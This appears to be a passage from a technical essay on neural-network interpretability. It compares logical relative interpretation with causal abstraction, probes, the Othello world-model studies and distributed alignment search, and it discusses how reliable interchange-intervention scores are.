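Formulas can also define rational weights. The weight 0.99 in the example is the only number $z$ for which $100z=99$. Joining such formulas layer by layer gives one formula that links the input, the hidden states and the output. "Some input leads to this state" is then also a formula, so every sentence about the reachable states is still a sentence about the real numbers, and the earlier argument applies.

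A translation can't avoid this by using a probe weight that no program can compute. Because Q has finitely many axioms, "some weights make the translated axioms true" is a single sentence about the reals. If it were true, it would also be true of the real algebraic numbers, so a formula could define suitable weights.

The failure doesn't depend on addition or multiplication. It also occurs for a human theory in which the numbers come in order, there is a first one, and each has another immediately after it. Any translation of "x comes no later than y" would have to pick out a set of ten objects for the tenth number, a thousand for the thousandth, and so on. In the real numbers, there is a limit to how large a finite set each formula can pick out, roughly because it contains only certain polynomials, each with a limited number of roots, so no formula can serve as the translation. Alex Wilkie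 proved in the 1990s that such a limit still exists when the exponential function is added. Language models use that function to turn scores into probabilities, so the argument also covers Llama-2-7B for inputs of any fixed length.

Such networks may still be good at addition. The numbers up to a million, with addition defined wherever the result stays in range, form a finite structure, and the real numbers can interpret the theory of any finite structure. The only claim the network theory fails to interpret is that the numbers go on forever.

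The argument also doesn't apply to a network that runs in a loop or reads back its own written reasoning. We can write a formula for three steps or for three hundred, but in general no single formula about real numbers can express "after some number of steps". Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that looping networks with rational weights can carry out any computation, and Jorge Pérez and colleagues later proved something similar for transformers, the design behind most language models. Both proofs assume unlimited steps and unlimited precision. Under those assumptions, we can translate "z is the sum of x and y" as "the run that starts from x and y ends with z". A theory of all possible runs can then interpret Q, but that theory is undecidable, so no algorithm can check every translated sentence.

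Actual computers have finite memory, so a literal description of one includes only finitely many states and can't interpret Q, with or without loops. The same is presumably true of brains, and nobody concludes that mathematicians lack the concept of number. This suggests that a list of truths about a network's internal states may be the wrong place to look for its theory of numbers.

### What the network believes

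A second rule would put a network's beliefs into its theory. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should explain AI systems through their propositional attitudes, which are attitudes towards a proposition, such as belief or desire. Finding active concepts is not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

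The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls *thought logging*. A second system would take a full specification of the first and list its most relevant attitudes over time. In a sample log for a chess program, the entries are the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. (A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1.)

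We could get a network's theory from such a log by dropping the goals, treating the judgments as axioms and adding everything that follows from them. If the judgments included Q's seven axioms, the theory would contain Q, whatever formulas describe the network's layers.

Chalmers points out that a full log might be infinite, because a system that believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. This is harmless here, since a logical theory is infinite for the same reason. A more serious problem is that adding all the consequences would credit a network that believes some axioms with believing every theorem that follows from them, including those with proofs too long for anyone to read. Chalmers suggests keeping only *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at the time, and not *dispositional* ones, which are stored in the weights until something activates them. But then the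 log is a finite list that may not contain even simple consequences of its own entries.

A theory built from a network's credences can be inconsistent. Suppose a lottery has five tickets and one winner, and we count any judgment with a credence of at least 0.8 as a belief. The network then counts as believing of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one will win. Together these beliefs are contradictory, and in classical logic a contradiction proves every sentence. The resulting theory interprets every human theory, so an incoherent network would pass the test for every concept. A similar problem arises if a language model's answers vary with the wording of the question. Chalmers suggests treating such answers as different judgments at different times, without a stable belief behind them, in which case we would need a separate theory for each moment.

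The rule also assumes a solution to the problem it was meant to help with, because the log's entries are in English. If the network theory already contains the word "diamond", interpreting the human theory in it is easy, but only because the logging system has already translated hidden states into English. We would still need to know whether that translation was right. Chalmers expects the answer to come from *psychosemantics*, the study of what gives mental states their content, but acknowledges that no complete theory of this kind exists. The halting problem might set a further limit, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop, and some of a system's attitudes could depend on whether a program stops.

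### What probes find

Researchers currently have probes, but no complete list of states or thought log. A third rule would therefore include in the network's theory the general sentences that are true of the probes' outputs in the states researchers have tested.

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, came close to checking such sentences. They drew images in 18 invented categories, such as "dax", each defined by a layout, a shape and a type of edge. They fitted a linear probe for each property and used the probes to test whether images in a category had its three defining properties. In effect, they checked the translation of "every dax is horizontal". The networks did well, even on categories left out of the probes' training. But they failed a causal test, in which removing a property from the hidden state should disrupt exactly the labels that depend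 on it. Lovering and Pavlick thought that better tools for removing properties might change this result.

A translation in Tarski's sense assigns a formula to each symbol and builds the translations of whole sentences from those formulas, so a separate probe for every sentence would not be one. Chalmers describes work by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt that comes closer. They fit one probe for names, one for countries and one for which name goes with which country, and can then read off "Greg lives in Italy" without a probe for that sentence.

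A regularity in the probes' outputs may come from the inputs rather than the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe with a *floor*, the best score that a predictor achieves from simple features of the input alone. On two datasets of statements comparing numbers, predictors using only patterns of letters and words predicted whether a statement was true with 97% to 99% accuracy. An equally high score from a probe on those datasets would be little evidence about the network. But when Garg trained the same kind of predictor on those datasets and tested it on statements about Spanish vocabulary, it scored 49%, while published probes scored 97%.

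### Harding's three conditions

Whichever rule we choose, we can ask to what extent a translation would guarantee what philosophers mean by "representation". Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives three conditions under which a network's activations represent a property.

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. Harding's test is whether someone can train a probe that predicts the property well on new inputs.
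- **Use.** The network uses this information to do its task. To test this, a researcher changes the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, leaves them otherwise as unchanged as possible, and sees whether performance falls.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the property in a particular case. In one of Harding's examples, a language model rejects the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it takes "waltzes" for a verb.

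A translation can preserve theorems without its terms tracking anything outside the network. The translated terms only have to relate to one another as the theory requires, as happened with the theory of strict orders and the network with random weights. Adding facts about particular inputs to the human theory, such as "picture 17 shows a diamond", would partly connect the terms to things outside the network.

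It also doesn't guarantee that the network uses the concept. A formula can pick out a part of the hidden state that no later layer reads, as with the birth-year probes that hardly affected Llama's predictions. To capture use, the network theory would have to include statements about what happens when someone changes a state, as causal models do.

A translation allows a network to misrepresent its situation, but only in ways the human theory permits. Suppose the toy network is in the state (2, −1) while a glass copy sits on the pedestal. The network then represents a diamond that isn't there, but the axiom still holds. In the state (0, 1), it would represent a diamond on an empty pedestal, and the interpretation would fail. People are not held to this standard, since someone can have the concept of a diamond and occasionally believe something incoherent about one.

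Philosophers disagree about whether the third condition belongs on the list. *Representation in large language models* leaves it out because representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that it matters what "information" means. On Fred Dretske's account, a state carries the information that it is raining only if it is raining, so if representing were just carrying information in this sense, no state could misrepresent.

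*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) has only two conditions, which resemble information and use. A part of the network must be active when the concept applies, and removing or altering that part must change the concept's role in the network's predictions. Freiesleben adds that learning a concept is a matter of degree. For example, a child may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones. Interpretation has no degrees, but splitting up the human theory has a similar effect, since a network's theory might interpret the part about positive numbers and not the rest.

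### Othello

The best-known experiments on these questions use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. The human theory of the game is short and exact, so a program can compute the true board after any sequence of moves.

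In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million random games of Othello. It saw each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They then fitted probes to the network to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the rate of about 27% for an untrained network. Non-linear probes, themselves small networks, were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially non-linear way.

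Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a linear probe's accuracy depended on how the discs were labeled. Their linear probes for black and white were never more than 75% accurate. When they relabeled the discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time.

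In logical terms, the two vocabularies are synonymous once we know whose turn it is. If "odd" means that the number of the current move is odd, then

$$\mathrm{Black}(s)\leftrightarrow\big(\mathrm{odd}\wedge \mathrm{Mine}(s)\big)\vee\big(\neg\mathrm{odd}\wedge \mathrm{Yours}(s)\big)$$

A relative interpretation can use any formula, so when two human theories are equivalent, a translation of either one's vocabulary gives a translation of the other's. A linear probe can't express the either-or formulas this can require. If we take the network's theory to be what linear probes find, its contents depend on which of the two human theories the researcher started with.

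Garg's floor makes the contrast sharper. A predictor that knows who placed each disc, but ignores all the flips, gets 80% of squares right. We can express a probe's score as the share it recovers of the gap between this floor and a perfect score. For the linear black-and-white probe, which scored 74% in Garg's analysis, this is

$$\frac{0.74-0.80}{1-0.80}=-0.30$$

so the probe gives no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovers 92% of the corresponding gap.

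Even 99.6% accuracy per square may be too low for an interpretation. A board has 64 squares, so if the errors were independent, the probe would get the whole board right only about $0.996^{64}\approx77\%$ of the time. A rule of Othello that relates several squares would then have many exceptions, and a network theory that contains only statements true without exception would not prove the rule.

The evidence that the network uses the board is strong. Li and colleagues altered the activations so that the non-linear probe's output showed one disc as the other color, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. For boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Nanda and colleagues did about as well by adding the probe's direction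 for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

But the network does not always work out the legal moves from the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. They suggest that a simpler rule may be enough when few squares are empty. So the rule "A move is legal exactly when it traps a disc" can be true of the probes' readings even when the network didn't use the whole board to find the move.

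These experiments started from known boards, but *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that models trained on Othello moves can, in some cases, be matched to positions on a board with up to 99% accuracy without that supervision. This is encouraging for ontology identification, where nobody has a complete set of correct labels, though the human theory of diamonds is much less exact than the rules of Othello.

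### Symbols inside vectors

An Othello board has a fixed list of squares, but sentences can combine words in endless ways. If a network simply added up a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same hidden state. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested an old proposal about how vectors could keep such sentences apart. Each word (the filler) has a vector $f_i$, each position (the role) has a vector $r_i$, and the network stores their products:

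$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. $W$ and $b$ transform the total into a hidden state.

The formula is restrictive enough to fail. If the roles are "first", "second" and so on, for instance, the states for strings of letters must obey

$$E(\mathrm{QMZ})-E(\mathrm{QS})+E(\mathrm{VS})=E(\mathrm{VMZ})$$

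McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters, then replaced the networks' hidden states with the formula's output. When the roles counted from both ends of the list, the networks still gave fully correct answers at least 97% of the time on average, for all twelve combinations of task and design. When the roles ignored order, the results were poor. A scheme with 729 roles did worse than the successful one with 21, so having more numbers to adjust can't alone explain the success.

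They also found this structure in seven large language models. In one of them, GPT-OSS-20b, they replaced the hidden states for the input at every layer while the model did arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar tasks, and its behavior stayed largely the same. They also edited the structure. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the hidden state for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

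This gives a network's theory a general formula for "word w fills role r in state s", which separate probes lack. The formula covers combinations absent from the fitting, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. A translation in Tarski's sense needs this because it has to handle sentences that nobody has tested. But the formula describes the input text, so it can express that "diamond" is the subject of a sentence without expressing anything about diamonds.

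The formula may also make distinctions that the network does not. McCoy and colleagues point out that if a network encoded only positions from the left, a formula with positions from both ends would fit it perfectly. A good fit shows that the formula captures the information in the hidden states, but it doesn't show that the network makes every distinction allowed by the roles the researcher chose.

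McCoy and colleagues trained separate decoders to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's hidden state at the sentence's final period. For complex sentences, the decoders did better with the formula's output than with the hidden states they had trained on. McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the language models have the symbolic structure but realize it imperfectly. If so, we could handle exceptions by letting the network theory describe the ideal structure, which obeys the theory's laws exactly, and treating small departures as noise. We would then have to decide which departures are small. The state (0, 1), with a diamond on an empty pedestal, might be noise, or it might show that the probe's formula is the wrong translation of "diamond".

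## Causal abstraction: translations that preserve interventions

A theory of a network can show that the network uses a concept only if the theory includes statements about what would happen if someone changed a hidden state directly. Causal abstraction starts from such statements and specifies when a simple causal model and a detailed one describe the same system.

### Causal models and hard interventions

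A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. Geiger, Harding and Icard's main example is a task from psychology in which the subject sees two pairs of pictures and judges whether the relation in the first pair, "same" or "different", also holds in the second. The correct answer is "yes" for two identical shapes followed by two identical faces, and for two different shapes followed by two different faces. Humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at the task, but pigeons have not.

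One obvious method is to compare the pictures within each pair and then compare the two results. As a causal model, this is a circuit with four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, each 0 or 1, and three further variables:

$$B_1=[A_1=A_2]\qquad B_2=[A_3=A_4]\qquad C=[B_1=B_2]$$

The brackets give 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), $B_1$ is 1, $B_2$ is 0 and $C$ is 0, which means "no".

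A hard intervention fixes some variables at chosen values and cuts them off from whatever normally determines them. If we fix $B_2$ at 1 on the same input, $C$ becomes 1. The inputs $A_3$ and $A_4$ are still 0 and 1, so the circuit is now in a state it never reaches without an intervention. A theory of its reachable states does not describe what follows from this one.

### Two routes to the same result

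Let $L$ be a detailed ("low-level") model, such as a neural network, and $H$ a simple ("high-level") one, such as the circuit. Write $L_i$ for the detailed model under the intervention $i$, and $\mathrm{Run}(L_i)$ for the values that all its variables then take. We need two maps. One, $\tau$, turns states of $L$ into states of $H$. The other, $\omega$, turns interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$. The pair is an *exact transformation* if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

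$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this condition in 2017. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) explains a closely related one, under which running the detailed model with an intervention and then simplifying the result must give the same state as simplifying the intervention and then running the simple model.

For example, in *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023), the detailed model records whether a patient took 300, 400, 500 or 600 mg of aspirin, and the simple model records only whether they took any. The simplification works if every dose has the same outcome for a given patient. If 300 mg cures a headache and 600 mg also causes nausea, "took aspirin" has no single effect, and no simple model with that variable can satisfy the equation.

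Both maps may be partial, so they can omit some detailed states or interventions, but together they must reach every state and intervention of $H$. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) gives an example of why this is useful. Its detailed model gives an object's velocity, height and mass, and its simple model describes the object's energy. Setting the mass alone doesn't set the energy, which still depends on velocity and height, so this intervention has no counterpart in the simple model. Leaving such interventions out gives a sensible abstraction.

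### A network small enough to check

In a *constructive abstraction*, each variable of $H$ corresponds to a group of variables in $L$, and the groups don't overlap. Each group has a map from its values to values of the corresponding variable in $H$. Some variables of $L$ may belong to no group. The groups and maps together make up an alignment, and they determine $\tau$ and $\omega$.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a network that implements the circuit. It takes four numbers, which we will restrict to 0 and 1, and computes four hidden units:

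$$h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2)\qquad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1)$$

$$h_3=\max(0,x_3-x_4)\qquad h_4=\max(0,x_4-x_3)$$

The sum $p=h_1+h_2$ is 0 if the first two inputs are the same and 1 if they differ, and $q=h_3+h_4$ does the same for the other pair. The next layer computes

$$k_1=\max(0,p-q)\qquad k_2=\max(0,q-p)\qquad k_3=p\qquad k_4=q$$

and the output is

$$y=\max(0,\;k_1+k_2-0.99k_3-0.99k_4)$$

The network's answer is "yes" if $y$ is 0 and "no" if it is positive. (The paper prints the last two weights without their minus signs, but then two differing pairs would give $y=1.98$ and the wrong answer. A larger version of the network, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) describe in *Causal Abstraction*, subtracts these terms.)

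The alignment matches $A_1, \dots, A_4$ with the four inputs and $C$ with the output. It matches $B_1$ with the pair $(h_1,h_2)$, which counts as 1 if the two numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. It matches $B_2$ with $(h_3,h_4)$ in the same way. The units $k_1, \dots, k_4$ correspond to nothing in the circuit.

We can now test the alignment with an *interchange intervention*. This sets an internal variable to the value it would have taken on a different input, which researchers call the source. The input that the network is processing is the base. Let the base be (1, 1, 0, 1), and let the source be any input that begins with (0, 1). On the source, $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 1, and we copy these two numbers into the run on the base:

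| | $h_1,h_2,h_3,h_4$ | $k_1,k_2,k_3,k_4$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| After copying | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

The circuit gives the same answers. Its output on the base is "no". On the source, $B_1$ is 0. If we copy this value into the base, where $B_2$ is also 0, the output becomes "yes".

With 16 possible inputs, there are 256 combinations of base and source for an intervention on $B_1$, another 256 for $B_2$, and 4,096 for interventions on both at once with separate sources. We don't have to try them all, because everything after the first hidden layer depends only on $p$ and $q$. The network's output $y$ is 0 when $p$ and $q$ are both 0 or both 1, and 0.01 when one is 0 and the other is 1. The circuit's output matches in all four cases, so the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network.

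The proof requires the map for $B_1$ to be partial. Suppose someone sets $h_1$ and $h_2$ both to 5 while the other pair of inputs match. Because the two numbers are equal, the map would assign them "same", and the circuit would answer "yes". But $p$ is then 10 and $y$ is $10-9.9=0.1$, so the network answers "no". The map must therefore cover only the pairs that some binary input produces, which are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The proof also requires the inputs themselves to be binary. On (1, 0, 0.001, 0), both pairs of inputs differ, but $y$ is about 0.008 and the network gets the answer wrong.

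Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that three operations are enough to build any alignment: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Here we drop $k_1$ to $k_4$, merge $h_1$ and $h_2$ into a pair, and merge (1, 0) and (0, 1) into the single value "different". Careless merging can destroy the causal structure. In one of their examples, $X$ is 0 or 1 and $Y$ is $X+2$. If we merge both values of $X$ into one, no rule can compute $Y$ from the merged value.

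### Redrawing the variables

A researcher built this network by hand so that separate units would hold separate facts, but training usually spreads each fact across many units. Before grouping a trained network's variables, we may have to replace them with new ones that describe the same system.

In this literature, a *translation* is a bijection between the settings of the old variables and the settings of the new ones, so no information is lost. The translated model is always an exact transformation of the original. $H$ is an *abstraction-under-translation* of $L$ if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of $L$.

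Geiger, Wu and colleagues give a small example in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The algorithm computes "$V_1$ and $V_2$", where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are copies of two true-or-false inputs. The network computes the same function, but its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

$$h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2\qquad h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2$$

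The network's answer is "true" if $h_1+h_2$ is more than 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1). Suppose we align $V_1$ with $h_1$, take (0, 1) as the base and copy $h_1$ from the source (1, 1). The algorithm's answer changes to "true", because $V_1$ and $V_2$ are now both true. In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.60 and $h_2$ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the answer stays "false" and the alignment fails.

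If we first rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Copying the first coordinate turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). When we undo the rotation and let the network continue, the hidden units sum to 1.88 and the answer is "true", as the algorithm predicts. The network contained the right structure, but along directions that matched neither hidden unit.

Other translations are harder to accept. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the picture task, which computes the answer in one step:

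$$D_1=[A_1=A_2]\qquad D_2=\big[[A_1=A_2]=[A_3=A_4]\big]\qquad C=D_2$$

Nothing depends on $D_1$. But if we define $B_1$ as $D_1$ and $B_2$ as $[D_1=D_2]$, we get a bijection, and in the new variables the second circuit is identical to the first. To intervene and fix $B_1$ at 1, however, we must replace two rules in the second circuit at once, making $D_1$ always 1 and $D_2$ equal to $[A_3=A_4]$.

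Geiger, Harding and Icard call this broader kind of operation an *interventional*. They require interventionals to behave like hard interventions in certain respects. For instance, two interventionals that target different variables must give the same result whichever is applied first. They propose that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the system. They are also inclined to accept this as an analysis of implementation, though they concede that a true claim that a system implements an algorithm may explain little. How much such a claim can explain depends on which bijections we allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if bijections are unrestricted, then under mild assumptions any network can be mapped to any algorithm.

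### Interpretation and abstraction side by side

The definitions of relative interpretation and constructive abstraction match closely, although the correspondence below is an extrapolation from them.

| Relative interpretation of $T$ in $S$ | Constructive abstraction of $L$ by $H$ |
|---|---|
| A formula of $S$ for each symbol of $T$ | A map to each variable of $H$ from a group of $L$'s variables |
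| A domain formula | The states and interventions that the partial maps cover |
| Tuples that stand for one object | Several variables merged into one |
| A formula that translates "equals" | Several values merged into one |
| $S$ proves the translation of each theorem of $T$ | Matching interventions have matching results |

The directions match as well. A relative interpretation translates sentences of the simple theory into the detailed one, and maps models the other way. In a causal abstraction, the statement "$B_1$ is 1" about the circuit becomes "$h_1=h_2$" in the network, while states of the network map to states of the circuit. Both literatures use the letter $\tau$, but in logic it translates sentences, whereas in causal abstraction it maps states. The causal $\tau$ therefore corresponds to the logical step from a model $M$ to the internal model $M^\tau$.

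We can make the parallel exact for the small network. Let the objects of the circuit's theory be the 2,187 hard interventions on the circuit (each of the seven variables can be free, fixed at 0 or fixed at 1). The theory has predicates such as "$C$ is 1 under $i$" and contains every true sentence about these interventions. Let the network's theory contain every true sentence about interventions on the network, in a language that can also express arithmetic on real numbers.

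The alignment then gives a relative interpretation of the circuit's theory in the network's theory. The domain formula picks out the interventions that $\omega$ covers, and two of them count as equal if $\omega$ sends them to the same intervention on the circuit. Fixing $(h_1,h_2)$ at (1, 0) therefore counts as equal to fixing it at (0, 1). The sentence "$C$ is 1 under $i$" translates to "$y\le0$ under $i$". The equation for an exact transformation ensures that the internal model is a copy of the circuit with all its interventions. Since the circuit's theory is complete, the interpretation is also faithful.

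The reverse doesn't hold, because the circuit has only finitely many interventions, so real arithmetic alone can interpret its theory even if the network does something else. Causal abstraction rules out such interpretations by requiring interventions on the circuit to correspond to interventions on the network, and the circuit's inputs and outputs to correspond to the network's.

The circuit that computes its answer in one step shows what this adds. In every state it reaches, $D_1$ is 1 exactly when the first pair match. If we translate $B_1$ as $D_1$ and $B_2$ as $[D_1=D_2]$, all three laws of the original circuit are true of these states, so a theory of reachable states interprets the laws. But changing $D_1$ by hand leaves the answer the same, whereas changing $B_1$ in the original circuit reverses it. Interpretation can distinguish the two circuits only if the theories include statements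 about interventions. Causal abstraction distinguishes them if we allow only hard interventions on the variables as they stand.

Relative interpretation can handle human theories that a causal model doesn't capture well. A deterministic causal model fixes the result of every intervention, while people leave many questions about diamonds open. "Every diamond scratches glass" also applies to any number of diamonds, whereas a causal model has a fixed set of variables. That set can be infinite, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use an infinite set to model an algorithm that sorts lists of any length. But the model still describes how the system gets from input to output. A network might correctly judge whether a diamond is in the vault without using any fact about carbon. An algorithm for that judgment would have no variable for carbon, so no interchange intervention would test whether the network's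 concept of a diamond fits the part of the human theory about carbon.

### Logical and categorical accounts

Published work makes parts of this parallel precise. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* takes an approach close to the logical one. It calls $\tau$ a partial translation map and uses it to translate counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened under an intervention. Its abstraction relation between probabilistic causal models is based on that translation.

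Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues connect hard interventions to the way logicians define truth. To decide whether a statement beginning "for all $x$" is true, Tarski used assignments, which give each variable an object, and considered what happens when the object assigned to $x$ changes. Such changes obey two laws. We can change $x$ and $y$ in either order, and if we change $x$ twice, only the second change counts. Hard interventions obey the same laws, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that every system of operations with the algebra of hard interventions has the same form as a system of changes to assignments. This connects interventions with quantifiers in a single language, but it isn't a translation between two theories.

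The nearest match to the whole pattern comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) separates a causal model into a graph, which shows what depends on what, and an assignment of actual mechanisms to that graph. An abstraction then has two parts:

$$\iota:\mathrm{Free}_H\to\mathrm{Free}_L\qquad\qquad \tau:F_L\,\iota\Rightarrow F_H$$

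$\mathrm{Free}_H$ and $\mathrm{Free}_L$ are the categories that the two graphs generate, and $F_H$ and $F_L$ assign the mechanisms. The map $\iota$ places the simple model's structure inside the detailed model's, as a translation of sentences does for theories. The map $\tau$ goes back from detailed values to simple ones. It must be a *natural transformation*, meaning that the two routes from detailed causes to simple effects agree. For probabilistic models, this definition is equivalent to one that requires matching interventions to give matching probabilities. Logicians who use category theory also treat a theory as a category and a model as a map out of it, so the resemblance to interpretation goes beyond wording. Still, $\iota$ translates dependencies among variables, not sentences with "not" and "for all" or proofs from axioms.

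*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) gives a more general account, also using natural transformations. It covers constructive abstraction, abstractions that use interchange interventions, and abstractions that first redefine the variables. It also defines a stricter version that compares individual mechanisms, and it takes first steps towards abstractions from quantum circuits to ordinary causal models.

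Like interpretations, exact transformations can be chained. If $H$ simplifies $L$ and $G$ simplifies $H$, then $G$ simplifies $L$. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) extends this to approximate abstractions, using an error measure compatible with chaining.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) objects that definitions of abstraction rest on intuitions about which models look like simplifications of others. It argues that the focus should be on interventional validity, which is roughly whether a model makes correct predictions about interventions. The paper constructs an abstraction that satisfies one of the strict definitions but loses interventional validity, and a useful simplification that keeps it but doesn't satisfy the definition. A model of a network could therefore pass the formal test and still mislead someone who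 relied on it to predict the effects of an intervention.

### Distributed alignment search

For the "and" network we knew which rotation to undo. For a trained network we have to find one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS) for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. The researcher writes a candidate algorithm as a causal model, then chooses a layer of the network and a number of coordinates for each variable of the algorithm.
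2. The search starts with some rotation $R$, which turns the hidden state $h$ into new coordinates $Rh$. This is the alignment map.
3. The network processes a base input and a source input. The method rotates both hidden states, copies the coordinates for one variable from the source to the base, and rotates the result back.
4. The network continues from the altered state, and the method compares its output with the algorithm's output under the same interchange.
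5. If they differ, gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce the error) changes $R$. The network's own weights stay as they were.

If $D$ is the operation that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to 0, step 3 replaces the base's hidden state with

$$h'=R^{-1}\big(Rh_{\text{base}}-DRh_{\text{base}}+DRh_{\text{source}}\big)$$

As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues explain, a hidden value stands for the value that the algorithm's variable has on the input that produced it, so the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance which hidden values mean "same" and which mean "different". If two inputs produce the same hidden value but different values of the algorithm's variable, the abstraction fails.

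Later versions relax some of these choices. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns how many coordinates to assign to each variable and applies the method to the language model Alpaca. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with any learnable, invertible alignment map instead of a rotation, and sets aside another group of coordinates for activity that doesn't affect behavior.

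The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of tested interchange interventions on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the base and the source are always the same input, the interventions change nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy. IIA is weaker than the equation for an exact transformation in one respect, because it compares only the outputs and not the other variables.

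Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network to solve the picture task perfectly, with the four objects as inputs. They then used DAS to test whether it computed the two comparisons as intermediate steps, and found an alignment with an IIA of 100%. Without a rotation, no grouping of individual neurons gave a constructive abstraction, because each comparison was held in directions in the hidden space rather than in a smaller group of neurons.

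They also got 100% on a second task, in which a language model judged whether one sentence followed from another when the two differed by a single word. For example, a sentence about a dog implies the same sentence about a mammal. DAS found a part of the hidden state that behaved like a variable for "the first word implies the second". But the researchers then found that this part held a representation of each word, and that the model had not yet computed the relation between them. In the picture task, the hidden state held the comparisons themselves, which the researchers couldn't break down into representations of the four objects.

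In logical terms, both results give a formula for a relation. In the language model, the formula must take two stored words and look up whether one implies the other, so the map does part of the computation. In the picture task, the network has already computed the relation. Both results still get a perfect IIA score.

### How much a score shows

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that a perfect IIA for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and in the algorithm. In practice, researchers test only a sample of interventions, and the score depends on which ones they choose.

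The "and" network shows how much the choice can matter. There are 16 combinations of base and source. With the wrong alignment, which matches $V_1$ with $h_1$ and uses no rotation, the network agrees with the algorithm on 15 of them, so the IIA is 94%. (A network that always output "false" would score 75%.) If we test only the four combinations in which the intervention changes the algorithm's answer, this alignment scores 75%. The alignment with the rotation scores 100% on both sets.

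Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, therefore asks researchers, before they report a score, to state how they draw both the inputs and the interventions. The IIA then estimates an average over a definite population. A test that replaces each internal coordinate with probability 0.1 supports a weaker claim than one that replaces each with probability 0.5.

Once the population is fixed, standard statistics can measure the uncertainty. If a researcher decides on $n$ random tests in advance, the true score lies within

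$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points. Getting within one point takes about 18,400 tests. Exact methods for yes-or-no results can do better when failures are rare. If all 1,000 tests succeed, for instance, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. Even then the result is weaker than a proof, since a single failing intervention is enough to refute an exact abstraction.

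The formula no longer applies if the researcher checks the score during the experiment and stops when it looks good. Asiaee recommends *confidence sequences*, which stay valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest one gives a margin of 9.5 points after 1,000 tests, more than twice the formula's margin. A version that adapts to how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

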